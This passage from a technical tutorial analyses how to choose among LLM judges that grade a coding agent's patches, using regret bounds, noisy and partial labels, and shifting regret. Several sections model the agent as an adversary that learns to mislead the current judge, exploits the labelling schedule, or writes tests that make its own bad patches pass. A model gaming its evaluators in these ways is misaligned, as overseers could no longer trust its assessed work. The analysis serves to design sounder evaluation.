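$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(A_1,\dots,A_t)\right] - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(i,\dots,i)$$

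In the example, policy regret is 511, or half the number of rounds, if the selector starts with A. With equal initial weights this happens half the time, so the expected policy regret is 255.5. Ordinary regret subtracts the sum of $f_t(A_1,\dots,A_{t-1},i)$, which is what judge $i$ would have lost if the agent had reacted to the selector's actual choices while the team secretly used $i$ all along, which no team can do. For a selector that averages the verdicts, the definition of policy regret uses the weights in place of the drawn judge, and the comparison puts all the weight on one judge from the start.

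The two kinds of regret are equal if the outputs never depend on earlier choices of judge. The team can arrange this in a trial by freezing the agent, deleting its notes after each task, and starting every patch from a copy of the repository without the earlier merges. A team that grades patches in a live project can't do this.

No selector can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive system. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses an adversary much like the agent above. It picks an option that the selector follows in round 1 with some probability $p > 0$, then sets every later loss to 1 if the selector followed it and to 0 otherwise. The expected policy regret is then about $pT$. With eight judges, the adversary can cause more regret by setting the later losses to 0 only if the selector first draws the judge it was least likely to draw. The selector draws another judge with probability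 at least 7/8 and then errs in all 1,022 later rounds, so its expected policy regret is at least 894. Recording all eight verdicts doesn't help, because the first draw determines the loss in every later round, and that loss is the same for all judges.

Arora and colleagues also point out that a rule can lower its regret by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose that following a certain judge always leads to patches in the next round that every judge gets wrong. A selector that keeps following that judge is wrong in nearly every round, but its regret levels off because every alternative loses as much as it does. They describe another adversary for Exp3, a version of exponential weights for bandit feedback, that sets each option's loss equal to the probability Exp3 currently gives it. The probabilities converge to equal values and Exp3's loss grows in proportion to $T$, although any single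 option used throughout would have lost far less. A system that learned to mislead each judge in proportion to the selector's probability of choosing it would have this effect.

A system with its own goals can also exploit the predictability of exponential weights. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Deng, Schneider and Sivan on learners that rarely choose an option whose past record is clearly worse, a class that includes exponential weights. In some games, an opponent can gain more from such a learner than it could by announcing its best strategy in advance and letting the learner respond, even though the learner's regret stays low.

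### Systems that remember only recent evaluators

The impossibility result depends on a first choice with permanent effects. If the system's outputs depend only on the judges followed in the last $m$ rounds, the selector can limit its policy regret by changing judges less often. Arora and colleagues call the method mini-batching. It divides the run into batches of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau > m$. At the start of each batch, a bandit rule draws one judge, and the selector follows that judge for the whole batch. At the end, the rule receives a single number, the judge's average loss over the batch. If the bandit rule has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds against adaptive adversaries, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

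$$\tau R\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

The first term appears because the rule makes only $T/\tau$ choices and each counts for $\tau$ rounds. In the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the agent may still be reacting to the previous judge, so the losses can differ from those the current judge would have had if the team had used it throughout. This adds at most $m$ per batch, which gives the second term. The last term covers an incomplete final batch.

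With $R(J) = C\sqrt J$, the first term is $C\sqrt{\tau T}$. It grows with the batch length $\tau$ while the second term shrinks, and setting $\tau$ proportional to $T^{1/3}$ balances them. Policy regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for the ordinary regret of the same rule. The next table uses Seldin's bandit bound, $\sqrt{2NJ\ln N}$, for eight judges and an agent that reacts only to the previous judge ($m = 1$).

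| Rounds | Best batch length | Bound on policy regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | 5 | 622 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 2,833 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 23 | 13,119 | 0.13 |

For the team's 1,023 patches, the bound is too high to be useful. It also assumes that the team knows $T$. Restarting with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on removes that assumption and multiplies the leading term by at most about 2.7.

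A bandit rule makes sense here even though the team records all eight verdicts on every patch. When judge A reviews a whole batch, the agent writes its patches in response to A, so judge B's recorded losses don't show how B would have done on patches written in response to B. If the team fed those losses into exponential weights at the end of the batch, it would again be minimizing ordinary regret.

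How much the extra verdicts help depends on the kind of reaction. In *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014) compare bandit and full feedback with counterfactual feedback, which reveals what every possible history of choices would have led to. The table shows how fast the best achievable policy regret grows, ignoring logarithmic factors. It combines the results they review with a lower bound from Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), *Online learning with switching costs and other adaptive adversaries*.

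| Feedback | No reaction | Fixed cost for each change of judge | Any reaction to the last $m$ judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Full | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Counterfactual | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |

Full information helps when the only reaction is a fixed loss added at each change of judge. Instead of drawing a new judge for every patch, a method called Shrinking Dartboard keeps the current judge after a correct verdict. After an error, it keeps the judge with probability $e^{-\eta}$ and otherwise draws again from the new weights. Each judge's probability of reviewing a given patch is then exactly what it would be with fresh draws, and the expected number of redraws is at most $\ln N + \eta L^*_T$. If the best judge errs on 400 patches and $\eta \approx 0.1275$, this bound is about 53 redraws in 1,023 rounds. If each change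 of judge adds as much loss as one error, the expected policy regret is at most 32.6 + 53, or about 86. The method works for outputs that don't depend on the judge, but it would be a poor choice against an agent that tries to mislead whichever judge comes next, because keeping a judge makes the next draw easy to guess.

Full information doesn't improve the order of growth against more general reactions. An adversary can give all eight judges the same loss in each round, based only on which judge the selector followed in the previous round and whether it had just switched to that judge. The eight recorded losses then give the selector only one number about one past choice, which is equivalent to bandit feedback with a switching cost. This adversary needs a memory of two rounds, but *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) proves that a memory of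 one round is enough to force a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, even with full information.

Some delayed effects do not raise the order of regret, though. Dekel and colleagues study a setting where an adversary fixes the value of each choice in advance and the loss in a round depends on the values of the last two choices. If the loss is their average, policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible even with bandit feedback. If it is the larger of the two, so that one poor choice causes a full loss in two rounds, the order rises to $T^{2/3}$. The order is also $T^{2/3}$ if the loss is the smaller of the two, so that only two poor choices in a row cause a full loss.

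### When the two kinds of regret conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states that against some systems with a memory of two rounds, no sequence of choices has both low regret and low policy regret. The table gives losses for two judges that produce this conflict.

| Judges followed in the last two rounds | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1/2 | 1/4 |
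| B and B | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 |

The agent here has partly learned to mislead a judge it has faced twice in a row, and a change of judge makes it write patches that mislead both. A team that uses A throughout loses about 511.5 over 1,023 rounds, and no other sequence of judges does noticeably better. But the team's regret is about 256, because B would have lost only 1/4 on each of those patches. Exponential weights would keep the two weights nearly equal, since whichever judge it used more would also err more. It would draw the same judge in two consecutive rounds about half the time, so it would lose about 11/16 per round, or 703 in total. Its regret would be close to zero, but its policy regret would be about 192. In this example, any sequence whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ has a policy regret of at least about $T/12$, because each change of judge leads to a round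 in which both judges err.

The published example is the same except that it gives a full reward for changing judges after two equal choices, a loss of 0 where the table has 1/4. With a loss of 0, the repeating pattern A, A, B, B would lose 1/2 per round on average, the same as using one judge throughout, and its regret would be negative. That pattern would do well by both measures, so the example as printed doesn't prove the claim, and changing the loss to 1/4 fixes this.

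The same work argues that such conflicts are unlikely if the system pursues its own interests instead of trying to raise the selector's regret. It models the two sides as players who repeat a fixed game, each using a learning rule with low regret. Both rules must also be stable, meaning that changing what a rule observed in the last $m$ rounds shifts its choice probabilities only slightly. Exponential weights is stable, with shifts that add up to at most about $m\sqrt T$ over the run. Each player's policy regret is then at most its ordinary regret plus a multiple of that sum, so it also grows as $\sqrt T$.

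This description might fit an agent whose developer retrains it in small steps on the judges' verdicts. It does not fit an agent that changes style as soon as it reads its last review, which is the kind that produced the losses in the table above. If the system has a long memory, the theorem also uses a weaker comparison, because it replaces only the last $m$ choices before each round instead of the whole history. For $m = 5$ and 1,023 rounds, $m\sqrt T$ is about 160 before it is multiplied by a constant that depends on the game.

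### Results from 2026

Two works from 2026 replace the strict limit on memory with other assumptions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) introduces repeated policy regret, which compares the player with strategies that may respond to the opponent instead of with one fixed choice. Its motivating example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Players with low ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 per round. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 and have low repeated policy regret, even though their ordinary regret grows in proportion to $T$.

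They prove that this regret can stay low only if the comparison strategy changes slowly over time and neither it nor the opponent remembers the past perfectly. Limiting memory to the last $m$ rounds is not enough, even for $m = 1$, because a player can store information about early events in its recent actions. The coding agent could do this without keeping notes. If the style of its first patches remains visible in the repository and it imitates that style, the first review can affect every later patch, even though the agent looks only at the current code.

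Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of earlier events fades exponentially. Once the last $L$ rounds are fixed, anything before them can change the probability of an action only by a factor between $1 - \gamma^{L+1}$ and its reciprocal, for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and $L = 9$, the change is at most about 0.1%. They give several algorithms under this assumption, one of which needs a subroutine that can solve hard optimization problems. Another is a simple gradient method, but it has low regret only against strategies that deviate in a single round at a time, and its bound grows exponentially with the number of past rounds it uses. A third works for the full measure if the opponent also changes its strategy slowly.

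*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) brings policy regret back down to order $\sqrt T$ against opponents with limited memory. This is consistent with the lower bounds of order $T^{2/3}$, which let the adversary change the losses arbitrarily from round to round. Here the opponent follows a fixed rule for reacting to the learner's recent policies, and a small change in those policies changes its behaviour only slightly. The learner also starts with a class of models that contains the true one. Under these assumptions, it can learn how the opponent reacts and predict its response to a different policy.

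The algorithm runs in epochs and doesn't need to know $T$. At the start of each epoch, it keeps all models that fit the data so far almost as well as the best one, and chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. It discards the epoch's first $m-1$ rounds while the opponent adjusts, then collects data for at most 2 rounds in the first epoch, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, and so on. A statistical test ends an epoch early if the new data contradict the model behind the chosen policy. Arora proves that the test is needed, because without it a single poor choice can last for a number of rounds proportional to $T$.

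For 1,023 patches, this schedule has about ten planned changes of judge, plus any that the test causes, compared with about 200 batches under mini-batching. With $m = 5$, the planned changes use up about 40 patches. But the team would need a class of models that includes how its coding agent reacts to each judge, and such a class is hard to specify for an agent built on a language model.

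## Where the reference verdicts come from and what errors in them cost

The bound of 32.6 in the running example applies to losses measured against the reference verdicts. When a reference verdict is wrong, every judge that was right about the patch gets a loss of 1 and every judge that was wrong gets a loss of 0. Reference verdicts can easily be wrong, because a test suite accepts a bad patch if no test covers the fault, and an engineer can misread a patch. Measured regret still stays below 32.6, but true regret, which counts errors against correct verdicts, can be much higher.

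### Errors in the worst rounds

Suppose an adversary makes $K$ of the references wrong, and compare the selector with any one judge $i$. A wrong reference turns every loss $\ell$ into $1-\ell$, which reverses the sign of the difference between the selector's loss and the judge's. In the worst case, the selector loses 1 more than the judge but appears to lose 1 less, so the measured difference is off by 2. Adding up all rounds gives

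$$\hat L_T - L_{T,i} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} + 2K$$

With 50 wrong references, the bound rises from 32.6 to 132.6. This bound holds even if the adversary sees the selector's draw before choosing a reference to falsify, because the patch and the verdicts already exist by then.

The true regret can come close to this bound. Suppose judge 1 is always right, the other seven are always wrong, and the first 50 references are wrong. After 50 rounds, judge 1 has 50 measured errors and the others have none, so the selector gives nearly all its weight to the bad judges. The next 50 references are correct, which leaves every judge with 50 measured errors. The selector starts to favor judge 1 in round 101, and its true regret over the whole run is about 115. With correct references, it would have been 16.7.

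No selector can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose two judges disagree on 100 patches and the references match each judge on 50. Either judge might have been right on all 100, which would make the 50 references that contradict it wrong. The selector's record is the same in both cases, so in at least one of them it makes at least 50 more errors than the better judge. So if an adversary can falsify a fixed share of the references, true regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

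The much smaller additional regret in Ito's earlier result, of order $\sqrt{C(\ln N)/\Delta}$, can't hold for true losses when $C$ is large. An adversary can make two judges look equally good for $C/\Delta$ rounds by adding $\Delta$ per round to the better one's measured loss, which uses $C$ in total. A selector that can't tell the judges apart then has a true regret of at least $C/2$ in one of the two possible cases. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) computes regret from the true average losses and lets the adversary change only the losses that the selector observes.

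### Random errors

Random errors do much less damage. Suppose each reference is wrong with probability $\rho$, independently of the patch, the verdicts and all earlier rounds. A judge whose true loss is $\ell$ then has an expected measured loss of

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell + \rho\,(1-\ell) \;=\; \rho + (1-2\rho)\,\ell$$

The first term is the same for every judge, so it cancels when we compare the selector with a judge. Expected measured regret is therefore $1-2\rho$ times the expected true regret. Since measured regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, the true regret against any fixed judge satisfies

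$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat L_T - L_{T,i}\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-2\rho}\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

At $\rho = 0.1$ this is about 41. The next table compares it with the worst-case bound for the same number of errors.

| Share of references that are wrong | Number in 1,023 rounds | Bound for random errors | Bound for the worst placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 33.3 | 52.6 |
| 5% | 51 | 36.2 | 134.6 |
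| 10% | 102 | 40.8 | 236.6 |
| 20% | 205 | 54.4 | 442.6 |
| 30% | 307 | 81.5 | 646.6 |

The team doesn't need to know $\rho$, because the selector computes its weights as usual. Resler and Mansour (2018), in *Adversarial Online Learning with noise*, prove an upper bound of the same order, $\sqrt{T\ln N}/(1-2\rho)$, with a larger constant that gives 115 instead of 41. They also prove that no selector can improve on that order, although their proof assumes noise rates above 1/4 and at least $e^{18}$ options, or about 66 million. One version of their algorithm replaces the measured loss $c$ with the corrected estimate $(c-\rho)/(1-2\rho)$. This affects the weights in the same way as a higher learning rate, since the subtraction is the same for every judge. Their theorem for a selector that doesn't know $\rho$ still uses a learning rate that depends on $\rho$, but the derivation above shows that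 the usual rate is enough.

The bound requires an error rate that is the same for all patches. Suppose half of the patches are easy and have perfect references, while the references for the hard half are no better than coin flips. Judge A errs 10 percentage points less often than judge B on the easy patches and 30 points more often on the hard ones. Over 1,023 patches, B makes about 102 fewer errors than A, but A is expected to have 51 fewer measured errors than B. A selector that follows A has a true regret of about 102, which grows in proportion to the number of patches.

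Resler and Mansour prove a general version of this, in which the noise rate $\rho$ varies by round and $1-2\rho$ is uniform between 0 and 1. If the selector can't see each round's noise rate, regret of order $T$ is unavoidable. If it can, it can ignore the noisiest references and reduce the regret to order $T^{2/3}$. A team could apply this by not scoring judges on patches that the tests barely cover.

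### References from the assessed system

Coding agents often write tests along with their patches, and a team might use those tests as the reference. An agent that has misunderstood a bug can write a wrong patch and then a test that the patch passes because both reflect the same misunderstanding. The resulting reference errors are systematic, since they all fall on bad patches and penalize the judges that correctly reject them.

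Suppose the reference verdicts wrongly accept 60 bad patches. A strict judge correctly rejects all 60 but also rejects 20 good patches, while a lenient judge accepts everything. The strict judge has made 20 errors and the lenient one 60, but their measured losses are 80 and 0. The wrong references have shifted the comparison by 120 errors, which is the worst case of $2K$ for $K$ wrong references. If the same number of references had been wrong at random, the strict judge's expected lead would have shrunk only from 40 errors to about 35.

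A close relative of the agent, such as another model from the same family, may share some of its misunderstandings and cause the same kind of error. An adaptive agent may also learn that such patches pass, so that $K$ grows during the project. The overall accuracy of the references doesn't reveal this problem, since they are right 94% of the time in both versions of the example. Engineers would learn more by rechecking a random sample of the patches on which the judges disagree and counting how often the wrong references favoured each judge. Tasks with verified answers that the agent has never seen, discussed in the next section, are another safeguard. A later section covers errors that all the judges share with the reference, which neither regret nor these disagreements can reveal.

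### When only some rounds have a reference

Even good references may be too expensive to collect for every patch. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, study this setting, which Helmbold and Panizza had proposed, and give matching upper and lower bounds. Suppose the team can afford about $m$ reference verdicts, or labels. In each round it flips a coin that comes up "label" with probability $q = m/T$. The selector then runs exponential weights on an estimate of each loss:

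$$\tilde\ell_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \ell_{t,i}/q & \text{if the team labels round } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This method, importance weighting, counts each labelled loss $1/q$ times to make up for the missing ones, so the estimate equals the true loss on average. The estimates can exceed 1, so the proof replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for $x \ge 0$. For any judge $i$ this gives

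$$\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{j=1}^N p_{t,j}\tilde\ell_{t,j} - \sum_{t=1}^T\tilde\ell_{t,i} \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{j=1}^N p_{t,j}\tilde\ell_{t,j}^{\,2}$$

Now take expectations over the coin flips. The left-hand side becomes the expected regret, because each flip is independent of the weights and losses in its round. A squared estimate is at most $1/q^2$ and is nonzero with probability at most $q$, so its average is at most $1/q = T/m$. The bound is therefore $(\ln N)/\eta + \eta T^2/(2m)$, and the best learning rate, $\eta = \sqrt{2m\ln N}/T$, gives

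$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat L_T - L_{T,i}\right] \;\le\; T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}$$

For 1,023 patches and 200 labels, this is about 148.

When the labelling probability is constant, a more direct argument halves the bound. Unlabelled rounds don't change the weights, so the labelled rounds form an ordinary run of about 200 rounds, in which exponential weights has an expected regret of at most $\sqrt{m\ln N/2}$, or 14.4. These rounds are a random sample of all rounds, so the expected regret over the whole run is $T/m$ times as large, at most $T\sqrt{\ln N/(2m)}$, or 73.8. This bound is 147.5 with 50 labels, 46.6 with 500, and again 32.6 with a label in every round.

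If the labels also contain random errors, we divide the bound by $1-2\rho$ as before. A team can use this to decide whether to label each patch more than once. Suppose it can pay for 600 verdicts, each wrong 10% of the time. Labelling 200 patches three times each and taking the majority reduces the error rate to 2.8% and gives a bound of 78.1. Labelling 600 patches once each gives a bound of 53.2. Single labels give the smaller bound at any error rate below one half, because a majority of three raises $1-2\rho$ by a factor of at most 1.5, while labelling three times as many patches divides the bound by $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. This reasoning doesn't apply to errors that favour particular judges.

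The probability $m/T$ depends on the number of rounds, which the team may not know. The team can instead label a fixed share $q$ of the patches and let the learning rate fall with the number of labels so far. The bound is then $\sqrt{T(\ln N)/q}$, or 103 if the team labels a fifth of 1,023 patches, but the number of labels grows in proportion to $T$. If the team labels patch $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt t$, it needs only about 63 labels for 1,023 patches and 199 for 10,000. With importance weighting and a learning rate proportional to $t^{-3/4}$, the decreasing-rate proof then gives a bound of about $1.18\,T^{3/4}$, which is 213 after 1,023 patches. The bound per patch still shrinks towards zero, but slowly.

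The team can often save labels by looking at the judges' verdicts first. When all eight judges agree, they have the same loss, so a label can't affect the weights or the regret. If the judges disagree on only 400 patches and the team labels a random half of those, the bound falls from 73.8 to 28.8. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) adapts the labelling probability during the run. In simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, its method collected only a small fraction of the labels, and its regret was slightly higher than with all of them.

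Random labelling gives no useful guarantee for very small budgets. With five labels, the bound for the running example is 466. Goebel, Solow and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors*, work with such budgets in agriculture, where a grower may get only two to five measurements of a vine's cold hardiness per season. They use past weather data to estimate how much the expert predictions will disagree later in the season, and use that estimate to decide whether to measure now or wait. This gave better predictions than measuring at uniformly chosen times.

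### Who decides which rounds to label

The bounds for random labelling fail if the agent being assessed can influence which patches get a label. Suppose the agent knows the schedule on which engineers review patches. It writes its patches so that judge A is right on the 200 reviewed ones and wrong on the other 823, while the other seven judges do the reverse. The selector soon follows A and makes about 800 errors, compared with 200 for each of the other judges. The selector's regret is about 600, far above the 73.8 for random labels.

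The agent doesn't need to do this deliberately. If its worst patches break the build, the tests may produce no result for them. Engineers may also skip the longest patches. A judge that does badly on those patches then looks better than it is. To prevent this, the team should flip the coin after the agent has finished and the judges have answered, and then obtain a reference for every patch the coin selects, however difficult that is. The probability of selecting a patch can depend on the patch or the verdicts, as long as the team keeps it above zero and divides by it.

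The selector can also bias the labels. If the team tests only the patches it merges, it never finds out when it has wrongly returned a good one. Testing a random tenth of the returned patches and counting each one ten times corrects this on average, but adds noise.

A label helps more if it arrives before the decision. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the selector can query the best option before it acts in $k$ rounds, and it observes the losses only in those rounds. The regret is then of order $T^2(\ln N)/k^2$. A team can apply this by testing some patches before deciding whether to merge them. If each round has a $k/T$ chance of a test, importance weighting with $\eta = 2(k/T)^2$ gives an expected regret of at most $T^2(\ln N)/(2k^2)$, because the errors avoided in the tested rounds offset the noise term in the bound. For $k = 200$ this bound is 27.2, which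 is lower than the 32.6 guaranteed when all 1,023 patches are labeled after the decision, because the team can act on the test results.

### When only the evaluator used receives a loss

The team could save money on judges instead of labels. If it queries only the judge that the selector draws, the verdicts cost about 5 dollars for 1,023 patches instead of 41, but each reference then scores only that judge. This is bandit feedback. The importance weight is now one over the judge's probability of being drawn, so the average squared estimate in the proof becomes

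$$\sum_{j=1}^N p_{t,j}\cdot p_{t,j}\cdot\frac{\ell_{t,j}^2}{p_{t,j}^2} \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^N \ell_{t,j}^2 \;\le\; N$$

This replaces $T/m$ with $N$ and gives a bound of $\sqrt{2NT\ln N}$, or 184.5, compared with 65.2 for the same method with all eight losses. The team saves 36 dollars but adds 119 errors to the bound, so the saving isn't worth it if a wrong merge costs more than about 30 cents. If the team also labels only 200 patches, the bound is 417.

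The selector can compromise by querying only some of the judges each round. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{(N/M)\,T\ln N}$ for a selector that consults $M$ of $N$ experts per round. Compared with consulting all eight judges, consulting two would require a quarter as many queries and double the regret bound, apart from constants.

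Full information sometimes takes almost no extra work to get. *Not-a-Bandit* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) chooses among draft models, small language models that guess a larger model's next words to speed it up. The selector can score every draft model against the larger model's output, just as one reference verdict can be used to score all eight judges, so it doesn't have to try out the others. Earlier work had treated the choice as a bandit problem. With seven draft models per target model, the larger model accepted up to 49% more tokens (words or parts of words) at a time than with bandit methods.

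In that application the losses arrive late, which multiplies the regret bound by roughly the square root of the delay. The same happens to the software team if test results come back nine patches late. The team can run ten selectors in turn, each handling every tenth patch, so that each has its previous result before it chooses again. Their bounds add up to $\sqrt{10} \times 32.6$, or about 103.

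In the problem of bandits with expert advice, $N$ experts each recommend one of $D$ actions, and the selector sees only the loss of the action it takes. For example, a team might merge one of five candidate patches on the advice of its judges and test only that one. The team can use the result to score every judge that recommended the merged patch, so the number of judges matters much less than under bandit feedback on the judges themselves. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) prove in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{TD\ln(N/D)}$. The upper bound was already known. To prove the lower bound, they divide the experts into about $D/2$ groups, each of which recommends only its own two actions, and make one expert slightly better than the rest. Observing one group gives no information about the others, so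 the selector has to search the groups one at a time.

With 800 judges, five candidate patches and 1,023 rounds, the formula gives about 161 before constants. If each result scores only one judge, the best possible order is $\sqrt{NT}$, which gives about 905. If the team can only merge or return a patch and always learns whether it was right, the loss of one action determines the loss of the other, so the team has full information.

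### What language-model studies have used as the truth

Experiments with these methods on language models differ in what they select and what they use as the reference. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) selects evaluators. It trains a language model on that model's own responses, ranked by a reward model. For each batch of prompts, a bandit algorithm called LinUCB uses features of the prompts to choose one reward model from a pool. The algorithm's feedback is the negative of the training loss, so a reward model scores well when the language model readily learns to prefer the responses that the reward model ranked higher.

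So the system being assessed supplies the reference. A reward model that shares the trained model's mistakes could score well, and low regret would only mean low training loss. Nguyen and colleagues did check the results against outside answers. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on three reasoning datasets was 1.45 percentage points higher with their method than with the best single reward model, and 2.67 points higher than with an ensemble of the reward models' scores. The training loss was therefore a useful signal in these experiments, but the results don't show that it identified the most accurate reward model.

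Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, select models instead. Their algorithm sends each prompt to one of several language models and can request feedback $m$ times, including on earlier prompts. Its regret is measured against the best model for each prompt, a harder standard than one model used throughout. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is of order $dT/\sqrt m$ when the feedback covers all the models and $dT\sqrt{N/m}$ when it covers only the model used, where $d$ is the number of prompt features. The table shows part of their results for six models, 40 features and 60,000 rounds. The simpler method requests feedback only on the current prompt.

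| Feedback requests | All models scored | All models scored, simpler method | Only the model used scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 672.9 | 631.6 | 3,583.4 |
| 5,000 | 214.1 | 218.7 | 2,295.7 |
| 20,000 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 1,567.9 |

Regret was less than half as large with 1,000 requests that each scored all six models as with 20,000 requests that each scored one. This supports recording every judge's verdict. When all the models were scored, going back to earlier prompts made little difference, and with 1,000 requests the simpler method did slightly better.

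The ground truth in this experiment came from GPT-4's rankings of the responses and a linear model fitted to its top choices. Two of the six models were versions of GPT-4, and they had the two highest win rates, 20.3% and 31.9%. They may well have been the best models, but the same rankings determined both the feedback and the regret, so the experiment can't distinguish that from GPT-4 favouring its own family.

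Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) also select models in *Which LLM to pick?*, but they use reference answers from the datasets as the truth. Their method, Online LLM Picker, runs exponential weights on importance-weighted losses. It is more likely to request a reference answer when the models' responses differ and the weights are still spread out, and it never requests one when the responses are all alike. A model's loss is one minus the similarity between its response and the reference answer. They measure similarity by word overlap on nine datasets and by comparing embeddings on the tenth. A correct answer in unusual wording can therefore have a high loss, which puts some models at a systematic disadvantage.

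The experiments tested more than 130 models on the ten datasets, with 500 random streams per dataset, and compared the method with four others that used the same number of labels. The table gives the regret on the unlabelled prompts for three datasets.

| Dataset | Prompts | Labels | Online LLM Picker | Best alternative | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 700 | 120 | 3.67 | 9.22 | 9.22 |
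| SQuAD (question answering) | 5,000 | 450 | 8.78 | 21.67 | 29.58 |
| Grammar correction | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2.25 | 2.27 | 2.31 |

On SQuAD, the method needed labels for 13% of the stream to identify the best model in every run, compared with 29% for the best alternative. The advantage almost disappeared on grammar correction, where the five models had similar scores. To find a model within 2.5% of the best on SQuAD, the method needed 20% more labels than the best alternative. Even random labelling had regret on SQuAD far below the worst-case bound of about 232 for seven models and 450 labels.

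These results may be harder to achieve in a live project. Turrin and colleagues adjusted the labelling probabilities so that each method used the intended number of labels on average over many complete streams, which a team that doesn't know $T$ can't do. They also drew the prompts in each stream at random from a single dataset, so which model was best didn't change systematically over time.

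## When a different evaluator becomes the best one

Suppose the developer of the coding agent replaces the model behind it after 511 patches. Judge 1 is right about every patch from the old agent and wrong about every patch from the new one. The reverse is true of judge 2, and the other six judges are always wrong. A team that used judge 1 up to the change and judge 2 afterwards would make no errors in 1,023 rounds.

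Exponential weights with the constant rate of 0.1275 makes about 523 errors. It makes 16.7 of them at the start, while the weight shifts to judge 1, and about 506 in the 512 rounds after the change. Judge 2 starts the second phase with 511 more errors than judge 1 and a weight of about $10^{-28}$. The gap shrinks by one error per round, so the two judges reach equal weight only in the last round. The decreasing rate does little better, with about 506 errors in total.

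Despite the failure, the selector's regret is only 12, well within the guaranteed bound of 32.6. Regret is measured against the best single judge, which here is Judge 2, and Judge 2 makes 511 errors, so it is wrong half the time.

The delay is just as long with less extreme judges. If the old leader has made $D$ fewer errors when the agent changes, and the new leader's error rate is lower by $\Delta$ from then on, exponential weights takes about $D/\Delta$ rounds to give them equal weight. With a lead of 50 errors and an advantage of 10 percentage points, that is 500 patches.

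### Shifting regret and its price

A more demanding benchmark lets the evaluator change. Shifting regret compares the selector with the best sequence of evaluators $i_1,\dots,i_T$ that changes at most $S$ times:

$$R_T^{(S)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\ell_t \;-\; \min_{\substack{i_1,\dots,i_T\\ \text{at most } S \text{ changes}}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i_t}$$

With $S = 0$, shifting regret is ordinary regret. In the two-phase example, the shifting regret of exponential weights for $S = 1$ is 523. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) points out that the new benchmark is harder to match because nobody knows beforehand where the segments begin or which evaluator is best in each.

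The benchmark must limit $S$, because no selector can compete with a sequence that picks the best judge in every round. If eight judges flip coins, then on nearly every patch at least one of them is right, so the best unrestricted sequence errs about 4 times in 1,023 rounds, while every selector errs about 511 times.

To find the price of a given $S$, treat each possible schedule of judges as an evaluator in its own right. A schedule with $S$ changes has $\binom{T-1}{S}$ possible sets of change points, $N$ possible first judges, and $N-1$ possible judges after each change. For five changes among eight judges in 1,023 rounds this gives

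$$\binom{1022}{5}\cdot 8\cdot 7^5 \;\approx\; 1.2\times 10^{18}$$

schedules, and the logarithm of that number is 41.7. (Schedules with fewer than five changes add almost nothing.) The guarantee for exponential weights depends only on the logarithm of the number of evaluators, so replacing $\ln 8$ with 41.7 gives $\sqrt{1023\times 41.7/2}$, or about 146.

| Changes allowed | Bound on shifting regret |
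|---|---|
| 0 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 74.9 |
| 2 | 98.9 |
| 5 | 146.0 |
| 10 | 196.8 |
| 20 | 264.8 |
| 50 | 389.2 |

The higher bound is useful only if the best sequence makes far fewer errors than the best single evaluator. When $S = 5$, the difference must be at least 114 errors.

Much of the increase in the bound comes from not knowing when the changes happen. A team that knows can restart exponential weights at each change. If it also knows how long each segment will last, the total bound for six segments is at most $\sqrt6\times 32.6$, or about 80. If it doesn't, it can use the decreasing rate, and the bound is 113. So a team that is told when the developer updates the agent should restart the weights that day. It needs the more general method for changes that nobody announces, such as a gradual drift in the agent's style.

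No method can eliminate shifting regret. If all the judges flip coins in each of six equal segments, the luckiest judge in each segment makes about 9.3 fewer errors than any selector, so shifting regret for $S = 5$ is at least about 56 in the worst case.

### Fixed Share

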